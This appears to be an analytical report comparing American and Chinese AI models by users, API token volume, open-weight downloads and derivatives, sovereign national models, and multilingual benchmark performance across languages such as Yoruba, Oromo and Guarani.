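OpenAI announced on 29 September 2026 that ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users, up from 900 million in February, according to TechnologyChecker's *ChatGPT Statistics Q3 2026* (2026). A month later Alphabet reported 1 billion monthly users for Google's Gemini app. A weekly count is stricter, because someone who opens an app once a month appears in every monthly total but in only about one in four weekly totals. ChatGPT's lead is therefore probably larger than the difference between the two figures.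 Adding the figures together would count many people twice, because many use both apps.

The Chinese figures in the table come from the research firm QuestMobile and are over a year old. ByteDance's Doubao has grown a great deal since then, but mostly inside China, where the American apps are not available.

India is now ChatGPT's largest national market by weekly users. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Executive Says India Is ChatGPT’s Largest Market by Weekly Users* (2026) reports that OpenAI's India head, Prabhjeet Singh, said the country's user base had doubled since January, but gave no total. India had passed 100 million weekly users by February, when it was still second to the United States, according to 凤凰网's *印度ChatGPT周活跃反超美国，登顶全球最大用户市场* (2026). If the doubling started from about that level, India has around 200 million weekly users, or a sixth of the world total. Its share of revenue is probably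 much smaller, since Singh also said it was hard to turn Indian users into paying subscribers.

Growth rates can also mislead. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) finds the fastest relative growth since 2023 in Africa and Asia, but a country that grows tenfold, from one million users to ten million, still adds far fewer people than India did this year. It also finds that more than half of active users mainly write in a language other than English, led by Spanish, Portuguese and Arabic. Hindi is not in the top three, so many of India's users must write in English or another Indian language.

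OpenAI and Anthropic measure use by country in slightly different ways. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) ranks countries by messages per person and leaves out business accounts and Codex, its coding product. Anthropic divides a country's share of Claude use by its share of the world's working-age population, so a country with 1% of that population and 3% of the use scores 3. In Anthropic's September 2025 figures, the United States accounted for about 22% of all Claude use and India for 7%, but Israel had the highest score, at 7, followed by Singapore at 4.6.

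Microsoft estimates how many people use generative AI from any company. Its latest report covers 147 economies, according to MediaPost's *Microsoft Tracks AI Adoption, U.S. Stalls* (2026), and puts the worldwide share at 18.8% of people aged 15 to 64 in the second quarter of 2026. The Thai news agency อินโฟเควสท์ (2026) reports that the United Arab Emirates came first with 73.3% and Singapore second with 64.3%. The United States was 21st with 33%, according to IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026). Building the leading models evidently does little to make a country's own population use them. Microsoft bases its estimates on data from its own products, adjusted for differences between countries, so they are probably weakest where few people use Microsoft software.

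An earlier Microsoft report, from January 2026, better shows whose models people choose. It estimated DeepSeek's share of use at 89% in China, 56% in Belarus, 49% in Cuba, 43% in Russia and 25% in Iran. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google serve none of these countries. In Ethiopia and Uganda, where people can use ChatGPT, DeepSeek's share was between 11% and 14%. So app use follows national lines where American companies don't offer service, but mainly because people there have fewer apps to choose from.

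### Tokens on an open marketplace

App counts leave out software that calls a model through an API, and one such program may serve thousands of people or none. OpenRouter, which lets programmers send requests to many companies' models through one account, publishes weekly totals that cover part of this API traffic.

OpenRouter handled 210 trillion tokens in the week to 22 November 2026, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026). One version of DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash accounted for 65 trillion of them, more than three times the combined American figure in the table above. A year earlier, the platform handled 7.18 trillion tokens a week, and MiniMax M2 was the only Chinese model in the top nine.

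The national totals leave about 80 trillion tokens unassigned, so they seem to cover only the nine most-used models, six Chinese and three American. The Chinese share of all tokens was therefore at least 53% (111.16 ÷ 210) and may have been much higher. Week-to-week changes in the national totals are even less informative. *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions* (Chu, 2026) reports that Chinese volume rose by 51% in the week to 11 October. That is a gain of about 29 trillion tokens, but the entire platform grew by only six trillion that week, so part of the increase may reflect Chinese models entering the top nine.

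OpenRouter counts only what passes through its own platform. According to Yicai Global, this excludes model developers' own APIs, cloud platforms, private installations and consumer apps. A bank that buys Claude from Anthropic or through Amazon's cloud, for example, is not counted. Programmers who use OpenRouter can also switch to a cheaper model most easily, because the platform is designed for switching. On Vercel, an American platform for web developers, open models from all countries handled nearly a third of AI requests in June, according to 龙 in *占比达41%！中国开源模型下载量超越美国*. Closed models, most of them American, presumably handled the rest.

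A lead in tokens is also a poor guide to income. Suppose that all the Chinese tokens in that November week had cost $0.80 per million, MiniMax's price for text that M4 reads, and all the American ones $8, Anthropic's price for Fable 5.2. The Chinese models would have earned

111,160,000 × $0.80 ≈ $89 million,

and the American ones 19,210,000 × $8 ≈ $154 million, with about a sixth of the traffic. Neither price is typical of its group, but the "Flash" models that lead the ranking are small and cheap, so the Chinese figure is more likely to be too high than too low. Yicai Global itself concedes that Chinese developers have trouble making money from their lead, and that foreign models remain very competitive for the tasks people pay most for.

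### Downloads and what people build from them

*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) counts downloads of about 1,500 open-weight language models from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing them. By its count, Chinese models overtook American ones in the summer of 2025. By March 2026, Chinese models had 56% of all downloads since late 2023, against 36% for American models and 8% for European ones.

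Nearly all of the Chinese lead comes from one company. Alibaba's Qwen models account for 942 million of the 1.15 billion Chinese downloads, and Meta's Llama models for 476 million of the 723 million American ones. Without those two families, American models would lead by about 247 million to 208 million.

Qwen's lead is larger in more recent counts. eWeek's *Alibaba’s Qwen Passes 3 Billion Downloads, Ahead of Meta and Google* reports that Hugging Face recorded about 2.045 billion Qwen downloads between January and July 2026, nearly five times Google's total (418 million) and nine times Meta's (227 million). These figures are not comparable with those in *The ATOM Report*, which covers a selected list of language models and removes suspicious spikes from the older data. Alibaba's own figure is more than 3 billion downloads. Fortune (2026) says they all took place in the past six months, but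 CCPIT's *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026) describes the figure as a running total across all platforms, including China's ModelScope.

Hugging Face logs a download whenever a computer requests a model's file. A software company whose automatic tests fetch a small model a thousand times adds a thousand downloads, while a bank that fetches a large model once, copies it to its own servers and uses it to answer a million customers adds one. Models with fewer than a billion parameters account for 83% of all downloads in the site's history, and those with more than 100 billion account for 1%, according to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026). One tiny model that helps search engines compare sentences had 1.55 billion downloads in seven months, three-quarters as many as the whole Qwen family.

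This explains why Kimi, the strongest Chinese series on Epoch AI's index, accounts for very few downloads. In February 2026, six small Qwen models had as many downloads (about 33 million) as all models from Moonshot, Zhipu, MiniMax, Mistral, Nvidia and OpenAI combined. Lambert and Brand therefore also compared models with others of similar size. Among large models, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super, both American, did best, with 17 to 20 times the downloads expected for their class. DeepSeek V3.2 had fewer than expected.

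Derivatives, which are models made by further training or adapting another model, are better evidence of what developers want to build on, because making one takes some effort. Chinese models were the base for 70% of new derivatives in February 2026, up from 10% in November 2023. The European share fell from 58% in January 2024 to 4%, as developers who had started with Mistral's early models moved first to Llama and then to Qwen. Constellation Research reports that Hugging Face counted 151,448 derivatives of Qwen and 82,506 of Google's models by the summer. Alibaba claims more than 300,000 for Qwen. Even Hugging Face's count includes many experiments that nobody else uses, since 86% of all models on the site have had fewer than 200 downloads.

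### American products on Chinese weights

Some derivatives do become commercial products. Cursor, an American coding-tool company, launched its Composer 2 model in March 2026 without mentioning that the model was built on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Users soon found out, and the company confirmed it. According to VentureBeat's *Cursor's Composer 2 was secretly built on a Chinese AI model*, Lee Robinson of Cursor said that about a quarter of the computing power behind Composer 2 went into the Kimi base and the rest into Cursor's own training.

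If Robinson's figure is right, Cursor used three times as much computing power on the model as Moonshot had. Moonshot may still have contributed more than a quarter of what makes Composer useful. Cursor trained the model on a large body of code and then rewarded it for completing programming tasks, which depended on the base already being able to read instructions and write programs. Cursor was evidently satisfied with the arrangement, since it used the same base and recipe for the next version, Composer 2.5, as *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* describes.

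Harvey, a San Francisco company that sells AI to law firms and counts OpenAI among its investors, announced its first model of its own on 20 August. Harvey Tenet is a further-trained version of Kimi K3. Harvey says that Tenet beats both K3 and the American models Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on long legal tasks, and that the training took two months on about 150 Nvidia B300 chips, according to IT之家's *OpenAI投资的美国AI公司转用中国开源模型* (2026). At an assumed rent of five dollars per chip per hour, that would cost

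150 × 24 × 60 × $5 ≈ $1.1 million,

which is very little for a company that investors value at $11 billion.

The two months of training that Harvey describes cannot all have used the public K3 weights. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reports that Moonshot unveiled K3 in mid-July and promised the weights by 27 July, less than four weeks before Harvey's announcement. Harvey may have had early access, or it may have started with an older model and repeated the work on K3. If it did the latter, a company can replace the base model under its product within weeks, and Harvey depends less on Moonshot than it appears to.

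Brian Chesky, chief executive of the home-rental company Airbnb, said in October 2025 that its customer-service agent used 13 models and relied heavily on Qwen, a Chinese model he called good, fast and cheap. The 13 also included models from OpenAI and Google, so no count lists Airbnb as a "Chinese" or an "American" customer. Airbnb's guests could not tell which model was answering them.

Most American open models above 100 billion parameters released in 2026 also started from Chinese weights, according to The AI Wire. When an American company runs a Chinese model on rented American servers, most of the money stays in the United States. Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after it unveiled K3 because it lacked the computing power to serve them. Releasing the weights let other companies meet that demand and keep the revenue.

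Price seems to be the main reason for these choices, along with the freedom to retrain the model. Analysts at the bank UBS found in June that about 60% of companies had put some limit on their AI spending, 龙 reports. One common response is "routing", in which software sends easy tasks to cheap models and difficult ones to expensive models. A company that does this can use models from both countries at the same time.

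Some buyers do choose models by nationality. Nathan Lambert, who co-wrote *The ATOM Report*, argued in 2025 that people vastly underestimate how many companies cannot use Qwen or DeepSeek because the models are Chinese. Some of these companies would run the weights on their own machines but still worry about hidden flaws in the code a model writes, as Willison explains in *What people get wrong about the leading Chinese open models*. These companies give up a cheaper or better model because of where it comes from, which is about the clearest evidence that customers follow national lines. Nobody has counted them, but Amazon evidently thinks there are enough to justify marketing Ergo as the American alternative.

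### Models from other countries

Several governments and companies outside the United States and China have paid for their own models. The table lists some of the best known. "From scratch" means the developer began with untrained weights.

| Country | Model | Release | Starting point | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | Mistral Large 4 | October 2026 | Mistral's own training | Nvidia (for its predecessor, Large 3) |
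| Switzerland | Apertus | September 2025 | From scratch | Nvidia |
| India | Sarvam 105B | February 2026 | From scratch | Nvidia |
| United Arab Emirates | Jais 2 | December 2025 | From scratch | Cerebras |
| United Arab Emirates | K2 Think | September 2025 | Alibaba's Qwen2.5 | Cerebras |
| Singapore | Qwen-SEA-LION-v4 | November 2025 | Alibaba's Qwen3 | Can run on a laptop |

Mistral is the only company in the table that tries to compete with the leading developers in every area. Its Large 4 model has about a trillion parameters. Mistral has published the weights, so a European company can run the model without asking anyone for permission. Mistral trained Large 3 from scratch on 3,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips. The company's largest shareholder is the Dutch company ASML, but American venture funds and Nvidia also own stakes.

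Apertus was built to be transparent rather than to match the frontier. Two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre trained it on up to 4,096 Nvidia chips and published the training data and code as well as the weights. Anyone can therefore check what went into it, which is impossible with Kimi, Claude or Mistral's models. Its larger version has 70 billion parameters, a fortieth as many as Kimi K3.

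India and Singapore have moved in opposite directions. Sarvam, a start-up in Bengaluru, built a model on Mistral's weights in 2025, then trained its next models from scratch on Nvidia chips subsidised by the Indian government. Singapore's national programme trained its first SEA-LION models from scratch in 2023. It later switched to adapting other developers' weights, first Meta's and Google's and then Alibaba's as well, and focused its own work on Southeast Asian languages. This makes sense for a small country, because Alibaba has already paid for the most expensive stage of training.

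The United Arab Emirates both trains its own models and builds on foreign ones. Jais 2 is an Arabic model trained from scratch, while K2 Think adds reasoning skills to Qwen. Both depend on chips from Cerebras, a Californian company. K2 Think, a national model from Abu Dhabi, therefore combines Chinese weights with American hardware and is hard to assign to either bloc.

### What a national model protects against

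The most obvious danger is losing access, as Anthropic's foreign customers did in June. A model on a hospital's own servers in Lausanne would have kept working through such an order, whether it was home-grown or a downloaded copy of Kimi, Qwen or GPT-OSS, because the hospital would have held the weights. A home-grown model has a further advantage when the hospital needs a new version. A foreign developer may stop publishing weights, or its government may refuse the licence, whereas a domestic team can keep improving its own model.

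Every chip in the table above is an American design. The US government could not switch off the machines in Lausanne, but it could refuse to license the next ones, and a country that can't buy chips can't train a successor model, however skilled its researchers are. In January 2025 the United States proposed a similar restriction, the diffusion rule, which would have limited chip purchases by a group of countries that included Switzerland and India.

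Data held in one country can also be subject to another country's law. American authorities can order an American company to hand over data it controls, even if the servers are abroad. OpenAI is planning data centres in India with the Tata group, starting at 100 megawatts, according to 凤凰网. The centres could keep Indians' conversations in India, but OpenAI would still have to obey American orders about the data and who may use the model. A hospital that runs its own copy of a model avoids both problems, and a Qwen model would again do as well as a Swiss one.

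The best argument for a national model may be language. A company in California or Hangzhou has little commercial reason to improve its model's Romansh or Khmer, and might not notice if they got worse in the next version. The Swiss team trained Apertus on text in over 1,000 languages. As Singapore shows, a country can improve how a model handles its languages without training one from scratch, but someone still has to collect the text and check the answers.

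None of this makes up for a weaker model. Suppose a frontier model is worth 100 a day to the hospital and a national one 60 (both figures are invented). In a year with a 19-day interruption like the one in June, the hospital would lose 19 × 100 = 1,900 with no substitute, and 19 × 40 = 760 with the national model on standby. If it used only the national model all year, it would lose 365 × 40 = 14,600. On these numbers, the national model is worth having as a standby but not for daily work. If the hospital could have only one, it should choose the frontier model unless it expected to lose access for more than 146 days a year (14,600 ÷ 100). A ministry of defence might reasonably decide otherwise, because a single day without a model could be disastrous for it.

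### Did the June order change what people use?

The order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 gave foreign customers a good reason to look for alternatives. At least one customer with foreign staff, Legion LegalTech, challenged the order in court. That summer Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, argued that a technology company shouldn't hand its core abilities to a "black box" API it doesn't control, and Satya Nadella of Microsoft warned against depending on a single supplier. But Hugging Face benefits when companies adopt open models, and both men were concerned with cost and control, not nationality.

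The usage figures show no sign of a general move away from American models. ChatGPT gained 300 million weekly users between February and September, and its Indian audience doubled in a year that included the order. These figures are weak evidence about Anthropic's customers, because the order did not apply to ChatGPT and most ChatGPT users had probably not heard of it.

Chinese models gained ground with programmers in 2026, but the order can't have started this. By Yicai Global's count, the week to 22 November was the 30th in a row in which Chinese models led American ones on OpenRouter, so the run began in the week ending 3 May, almost six weeks before the order. American volume held fairly steady in the autumn. It was 21.8 trillion tokens in mid-September, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Top US Rivals in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026), and 19.2 trillion in late November. Most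 of what the Chinese models gained in those months was new traffic.

Governments had also begun to pay for national models well before June 2026. Five of the six models in the table above came out before the order, and Mistral had been releasing weights since 2023. The order gave these programmes a real example of the risk they had described to their funders. Its effect may show up later, in budgets and in contracts that require a second supplier. A foreign company could sensibly respond to the order by keeping a tested copy of Qwen or Mistral on its own servers while still using Claude every day, and none of the three measures would record the change.

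## How well do leading models work in languages other than English?

The strongest models score nearly as well on translated exams in Hindi, Arabic or Swahili as they do in English. They do much worse on exams written in Ghana or Nigeria, and they often lose the meaning when they translate into a language such as Guarani. Developers mostly publish scores from translated exams, so their figures tend to overstate how well the models work in other languages.

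### What developers claim

A developer who says a model "supports" a language may mean that the app's menus appear in that language, that someone has tested the model in it, or only that the training data contained some of it.

| Product | Stated coverage | What the statement refers to |
|---|---|---|
| Claude app | 10 languages | Menus |
| Claude models | "Most world languages" | Text the models read and write |
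| ChatGPT | 59 languages besides English | Menus |
| Gemma 3 (Google, open-weight) | Over 140 languages | Training data |
| Qwen3 (2025) | 119 languages and dialects | Training data |
| Mistral Large 3 (2025) | "Dozens" of languages | Text the model reads and writes |

Anthropic makes the broadest claim, stating in *Multilingual support* that Claude can read and write most world languages that use standard Unicode characters. Unicode, which assigns a number to each character, covers nearly all scripts in use, so this condition excludes few written languages. About 4,000 of the world's roughly 7,000 languages have a writing system, so "most" would mean more than 2,000 languages, but Anthropic publishes scores for 15, including English.

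The languages available in an app's menus are a poor guide to which languages its model can handle. The Claude app has no Chinese or Arabic menus, but Anthropic tells users they can chat in any language. OpenAI's *How to change your language setting in ChatGPT* lists Kazakh and Mongolian but not Hebrew, which the models handle well.

Google says Gemma 3 supports over 140 languages. At the launch in 2025, it specified that training had covered that many but that the model was ready for use in just over 35. Google also publishes a single list of languages that all its hosted Gemini models support. The list includes both Arabic and Amharic, although the models' training data certainly contained far more Arabic.

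### Translated exams

MMLU, the exam that developers most often translate, has multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. The questions were written in English, and many come from American courses and tests. One version, Global-MMLU, covers 42 languages. Anthropic reports each model's results in other languages as a percentage of its English result.

| Language | Claude Fable 5.2 | Claude Opus 5.5 | Claude Haiku 5.5 |
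|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 99.8% | 99.3% | 98.1% |
| Chinese | 99.6% | 99.3% | 97.7% |
| Hindi | 99.4% | 99.2% | 96.6% |
| Bengali | 99.2% | 98.6% | 95.4% |
| Swahili | 99.2% | 98.3% | 94.0% |
| Yoruba | 98.5% | 96.3% | 87.0% |

Percentages of this kind can make a gap look smaller than it is to a user. Suppose that Haiku 5.5, the smallest and cheapest of these models, answers 90% of the English questions correctly (an assumed figure). It would then answer

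0.87 × 90% ≈ 78%

of the Yoruba questions correctly, so it would make 22 mistakes per hundred questions instead of ten. On the same assumption, Fable 5.2 would make only about one extra mistake per hundred.

Anthropic ran the models at their highest effort setting, which many customers won't pay for. It also left out questions that went unanswered or that its safety filters blocked. The excluded questions were at most 1.7% of the total for any score, but Fable 5.2's shortfall in Yoruba is only 1.5%.

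The bigger problem is that a translated exam still tests American knowledge. Someone in Ibadan who asks in Yoruba about a tenancy dispute needs an answer based on Nigerian law, and a model could score very well on the translated MMLU without knowing any. MMLU has also been public since 2020, so models may have learned some of the answers in training.

Translated exams show how much models have improved. *Checking in on multilingual large language models*, by the blogger multiplex, reports that GPT-4 scored higher in nearly every language tested than GPT-3.5 had in English. Google reports that Gemma 4 31B, an open-weight model small enough to run on one large chip, scores 88.4% on a version of the exam in 14 languages. The same model scores 67.3% on local exams in 91 languages.

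### Exams written locally

The second figure comes from *INCLUDE-2.0* (Romanou, Grandury and colleagues, 2026), the largest test of this kind so far. It has more than 220,000 questions from school, university, professional certification and licensing exams in 86 countries. About 78% of the questions were new to public datasets, so models are less likely to have seen them. Each question has four options, so guessing scores about 25%.

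Romanou and colleagues sorted the questions by what someone has to know to answer them. A physics question has the same answer everywhere, but the answer to a question about speed limits depends on the country. Some local facts, such as the dates of a major war, are easy to find in English. Others, such as the name of a traditional drum rhythm, appear mostly in local sources.

| Model | Same everywhere | Varies by country | Local, well documented | Local, little documented | All questions |
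|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 81.1% | 77.7% | 86.4% | 75.2% | 79.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 78.7% | 76.2% | 86.1% | 72.5% | 77.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 77.0% | 75.9% | 83.3% | 67.0% | 74.5% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 70.9% | 66.5% | 80.0% | 57.0% | 67.3% |
| Qwen3 32B | 64.3% | 54.6% | 62.7% | 43.1% | 58.6% |
| Apertus 70B | 41.4% | 39.5% | 45.1% | 32.2% | 38.5% |

All of these models do worst on local facts that are not well documented. Apertus, the Swiss national model, scored only 38.5% overall, although its training text covered more than 1,000 languages. Developers have released successors to all of the top-scoring American hosted models since Romanou and colleagues tested them.

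A wrong answer in Telugu could mean that the model misread the Telugu or that it didn't know the fact. To tell these apart, Romanou and colleagues also put every question to the models in English. They took the questions that a model answered correctly in English and measured the share, *D*, that it got wrong in the original language. They then compared regional questions with questions whose answers are the same everywhere:

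extra loss on regional questions = *D*(regional) − *D*(same everywhere)

This was 32.7% − 26.9% = 5.8 points for Qwen3 32B. The model lost nearly as much on physics and mathematics, so most of its losses came from difficulty with the languages themselves. The difference was 9.3% − 10.5% = −1.2 points for Gemini 3.5 Flash, so there is no sign that it can produce regional facts in English but not in the local language.

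The four leading American models scored 4.3 to 9.7 points higher on regional questions in the original language than in English. A question in Hausa might help a model recall what it learned from Hausa text, but the English translations probably damaged some questions. GPT-5.5 made the translations, and nobody checked them all. Gemini 3.5 Flash also scored 5.6 points higher in the original languages on questions whose answers are the same everywhere, such as those about physics. Language and linguistics is the largest subject in the collection, and a question about Hausa grammar may make little sense in English.

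Even within one language, the results depend on where the questions come from. Averaged over the models, asking in Chinese instead of English raised accuracy by 3.6 points on regional questions from mainland China but lowered it by 1.2 points on those from Hong Kong.

### African and Indian languages

INCLUDE-2.0 covers 32 African and 14 Indian languages. The table gives the best score by any model for some of them, including several where the models' ranking differs most from their overall ranking.

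| Language | Country | Questions | Best model | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarati | India | 321 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 92.2% |
| Malayalam | India | 886 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 86.8% |
| Telugu | India | 11,237 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 83.5% |
| Kannada | India | 541 | GPT-5.5 | 78.4% |
| Maithili | India | 245 | Gemma 3 12B | 47.1% |
| Dagbani | Ghana | 1,160 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 56.0% |
| Ga | Ghana | 1,837 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 46.3% |
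| Ewe | Ghana | 350 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 45.1% |
| Jju | Nigeria | 599 | Mistral 7B | 34.4% |
| Oromo | Ethiopia | 993 | Gemma 3 4B | 27.0% |

Oromo is the first language of tens of millions of people, yet the best model barely beat guessing. On 993 questions, random guessing gives a standard error of

√(0.25 × 0.75 ÷ 993) ≈ 1.4 points.

Gemma 3 4B, one of the smallest models in the study, is probably not good at Oromo. Its score of 27.0% is about one and a half standard errors above the 25% expected from guessing, and if two dozen models all guessed, the best of them would usually score higher than 27.0%.

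Romanou and colleagues warn against comparing scores across languages, because each language has different exams. Some low scores may reflect faulty questions or a wrong answer key. The best Galician score is only 31.7%, but Galician, spoken in north-western Spain, is very close to Portuguese, which leading models handle well. A fault in the test therefore seems a more likely explanation than poor performance in Galician.

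The same doubt applies to part of the African results. Romanou and colleagues counted the questions about local facts that the models, as a group, answered no better than chance in either language. These made up 13.6% of local-fact questions worldwide, but 34% in Ghana, 30% in Nigeria and 25% in Ethiopia. On nearly half of the Ghanaian ones, the models did significantly worse than chance, so many of them must have picked the same wrong answer. This can happen when a wrong answer is tempting or when the answer key is wrong. Most of the models tested were also small, and leading models may answer some of these questions correctly.

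Multiple-choice questions don't test whether a model can write. OpenAI launched a test in November 2025 that addresses this for Indian languages. *Introducing IndQA* describes how local experts wrote questions, ideal answers and marking criteria, much as they would for an essay exam. OpenAI found large improvements over two years but also "substantial room for improvement", and it too cautions against comparing one language with another.

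### Translating there and back

A model can translate an English text into Hausa and then back into English. If the meaning has changed, the model made a mistake in at least one of the translations. Anyone who reads English can spot the change, so the test doesn't require a Hausa speaker.

Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge (2026) argue in *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* that round-trip translation measures language ability better than exams do. They compared the exam rankings of six versions of three Chinese models, from Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba, with people's votes on LMArena. A mathematics exam translated into many languages had almost no correlation with the votes (−0.09), and the first version of INCLUDE had a slightly negative correlation (−0.26). Both exams mostly tracked the corresponding English tests of mathematics and knowledge. More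 than 96% of Qwen3 235B's errors on INCLUDE in Bengali or Chinese came from lacking a fact rather than misunderstanding the question.

Translation there and back had a rank correlation of 0.94 with the votes, which Skorobogat and colleagues call almost perfect. With only six models, that figure means that the two rankings differed by one swap between neighbours:

1 − (6 × 2) ÷ (6 × 35) ≈ 0.94

This is encouraging, but a few more models could easily change it.

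In the main test, each model had to translate 200 English texts, including scientific abstracts, polite requests and slang, through chains of four languages and back into English. The African chain runs through Swahili, Arabic, Hausa and Amharic, and the South American one through Portuguese, Quechua, Spanish and Guarani. Another model, Grok 4.1 Fast, compared the final English text with the original and deducted one point for a minor error, five for a major one and 25 for a critical one. A text needed at least 80 points to pass, so if scoring starts from 100, one critical error is enough to fail it.

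| Model | East Asian chain | South Asian chain | African chain | South American chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.0% | 95.5% | 78.5% | 40.0% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 90.5% | 90.0% | 60.0% | 4.0% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 91.0% | 77.0% | 41.0% | 15.0% |
| GLM-5 | 93.5% | 74.0% | 30.5% | 7.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2-Exp | 84.5% | 45.5% | 8.5% | 6.0% |

These are pass rates, taken from the "thinking" version of the three Chinese models. The South Asian chain consists of Hindi, Tamil, Bengali and Punjabi. Slang was the hardest kind of text, with an average pass rate of 31% across all models and chains, and many models did worse on it when they reasoned before translating.

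The long chains exaggerate how badly a model handles any one language. Each text goes through five translations, and one bad step can spoil it. If the chance of surviving were the same at each step, Gemini 3 Flash's 78.5% on the African chain would mean

0.785^(1/5) ≈ 95% per step,

and Qwen3.5's 41% would mean 84%. In reality the steps aren't equally hard, and the South American failures probably come mostly from Quechua and Guarani, since the same models translate Spanish and Portuguese well.

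The method can also overrate a model. A model might write stiff or rude Hausa and still recover the right English, because awkwardness tends to disappear when the text is translated back. It could even invent a word and then translate it back correctly. Skorobogat and colleagues tested idioms, ambiguous words and changes of tone separately and got much the same ranking of models. That supports the ranking, but only people who read Hausa could judge the quality of the Hausa.

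Skorobogat and colleagues tested no Claude models, and the only OpenAI model they tested was a smaller open-weight one, not a leading hosted GPT model. Google, Moonshot, Alibaba, Zhipu and DeepSeek have since released newer models.

### When another model marks the answers

Many researchers have another model mark written answers because marking them takes a long time, but that model may itself be weak in the language. Zubiaga, Soroa and Agerri (2026), in *Towards Reliable Multilingual LLMs-as-a-Judge*, tested three small models as judges in English, Spanish and Basque. Before any special training, the judges' marks had an average correlation with the reference marks of 0.60 in English, 0.47 in Spanish and 0.57 in Basque. The Basque figure would have been lower without one judge that its developers had trained for Basque. The judges also had a slight tendency to mark too high.

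Training judges with translated marking instructions instead of English ones lowered their correlation from 0.73 to 0.56. The reference marks aren't fully independent, because GPT-4o wrote each answer to earn a particular mark. Larger judges may do better, but these results are a reason for caution about any study in which a model marks answers in a language it may not know well.

In *Left Behind*, Beibitkhan (2026) wrote 50 questions and tested eight models on them in English, Kazakh and Mongolian, using human translations. Claude Sonnet 4.5 marked most of the answers against a reference sheet. The average score was 90.7% in English, 76.9% in Kazakh (13.8 points lower) and 74.0% in Mongolian (16.7 points lower).

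| Models | English | Kazakh | Mongolian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five American models | 92.2% | 88.2% | 87.3% |
| Qwen3 and DeepSeek V3.2 | 91.2% | 79.2% | 75.3% |
| Aya Expanse | 82.3% | 15.7% | 4.7% |

More than half of each average gap comes from Aya Expanse, a model from the Canadian company Cohere that often replied in Kyrgyz to questions in Kazakh. Without it, the gaps shrink to about 6 and 8 points. Beibitkhan describes Aya Expanse as a model for more than 100 languages, but that figure applies to an earlier Aya model. Cohere lists 23 languages for Aya Expanse, which do not include Kazakh or Mongolian.

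The remaining gaps matter, partly because users may not notice them. Averaged over all eight models, accuracy was 16 points lower in Mongolian than in English and fluency was 12.5 points lower, though Aya's garbled answers could account for most of the drop in fluency. The other models evidently wrote fluent Mongolian but made more mistakes than in English. When Beibitkhan told the models to translate the question into English, answer it and translate the answer back, the Chinese models improved by 2 to 4 points and the American ones got slightly worse.

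The American models were Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4.1 and Llama 4 Maverick, and none is still its developer's leading model. Of the results here, only Anthropic's own cover models at the frontier in December 2026.

### Do Chinese models lead in Chinese?

The available tests give little sign that each country's models are best in its own language, which would be a good reason for users to choose by nationality. On the East Asian chain, which includes Chinese, Gemini 3 Flash preserved the meaning of 190 of the 200 texts and Zhipu's GLM-5 preserved 187, a difference too small to mean anything. On Anthropic's translated exam, Fable 5.2 scored almost as well in Chinese as in English. American models do not have a large advantage in English either. On Beibitkhan's English questions, the American and Chinese averages differed by only one point.

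American and Chinese models differ more in languages that are not the main language of either country. On the African chain, Gemini preserved 157 texts and GLM-5 preserved 61. In Kazakh and Mongolian, the American models scored 4 to 5 points lower than in English, while the Chinese models scored 12 to 16 points lower, although both languages have many speakers in China. Qwen3 235B failed nearly every text on the chains that include Amharic or Quechua, which Alibaba does not officially support in that model.

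A model's nationality is still a poor guide to its performance. OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS 120B passed only 1.5% of texts on the African chain, far fewer than the Chinese models GLM-5 and Qwen3.5. Much of the American advantage in that study comes from Google, whose Gemini and Gemma models took the first two places.

Models rank in a fairly similar order across languages. Romanou and colleagues found a median correlation of 0.95 between their overall ranking of models and the ranking in each language. Gemini 3.5 Flash came first in 55 of the 91 languages. Another model beat it in each of the other 36, but the margin was statistically significant in only eight. In Azerbaijani, for example, GPT-5.5 led by 83.9% to 83.0%, even though ChatGPT's language menu does not include Azerbaijani. The overall ranking fails to hold mostly in languages such as Oromo, where every model is close to guessing.

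A Chinese reader would also want to know how Kimi K3.1 Pro or Qwen4 Max would do on Chinese exams, and which model writes the most natural Chinese. These tests don't measure either. The Chinese models in INCLUDE-2.0 had at most 32 billion parameters, and the translations ended in English. A Chinese model could well write the most natural Chinese.

### How many languages have a reliable test?

INCLUDE-2.0 covers 91 of the world's roughly 7,000 languages. Global PIQA, a test of everyday common sense, covers slightly more than 100. FLORES-200, a translation test, covers about 200, but its sentences have been public for years, so leading models may have trained on them.

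A stricter standard leaves fewer languages. Only 48 languages in INCLUDE-2.0 have at least 1,000 questions. With that many, a score of 75% has a margin of error of about 2.7 points either way. Slovak has 130 questions, which gives a margin of 7.4 points, too wide to tell most leading models apart. By this standard, the share of the world's languages with a usable exam is

48 ÷ 7,000 ≈ 0.7%.

The 48 languages cover a much larger share of the world's people than of its languages, because they include Chinese, Hindi, Spanish, Arabic and Bengali. For nearly all the other languages, developers and speakers have no score that would show whether a new model is better or worse than the last one.

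## Why do models work worse in some languages?

Models are weakest in languages with little text on the web, mainly because developers have less to train them on. The way models split up text also makes many languages slower and more expensive to use, but it probably affects the quality of answers less than the shortage of training text does. Skills that a model learns from English text carry over to other languages, but this helps much less in languages where the model can barely understand the question.

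### How much text there is

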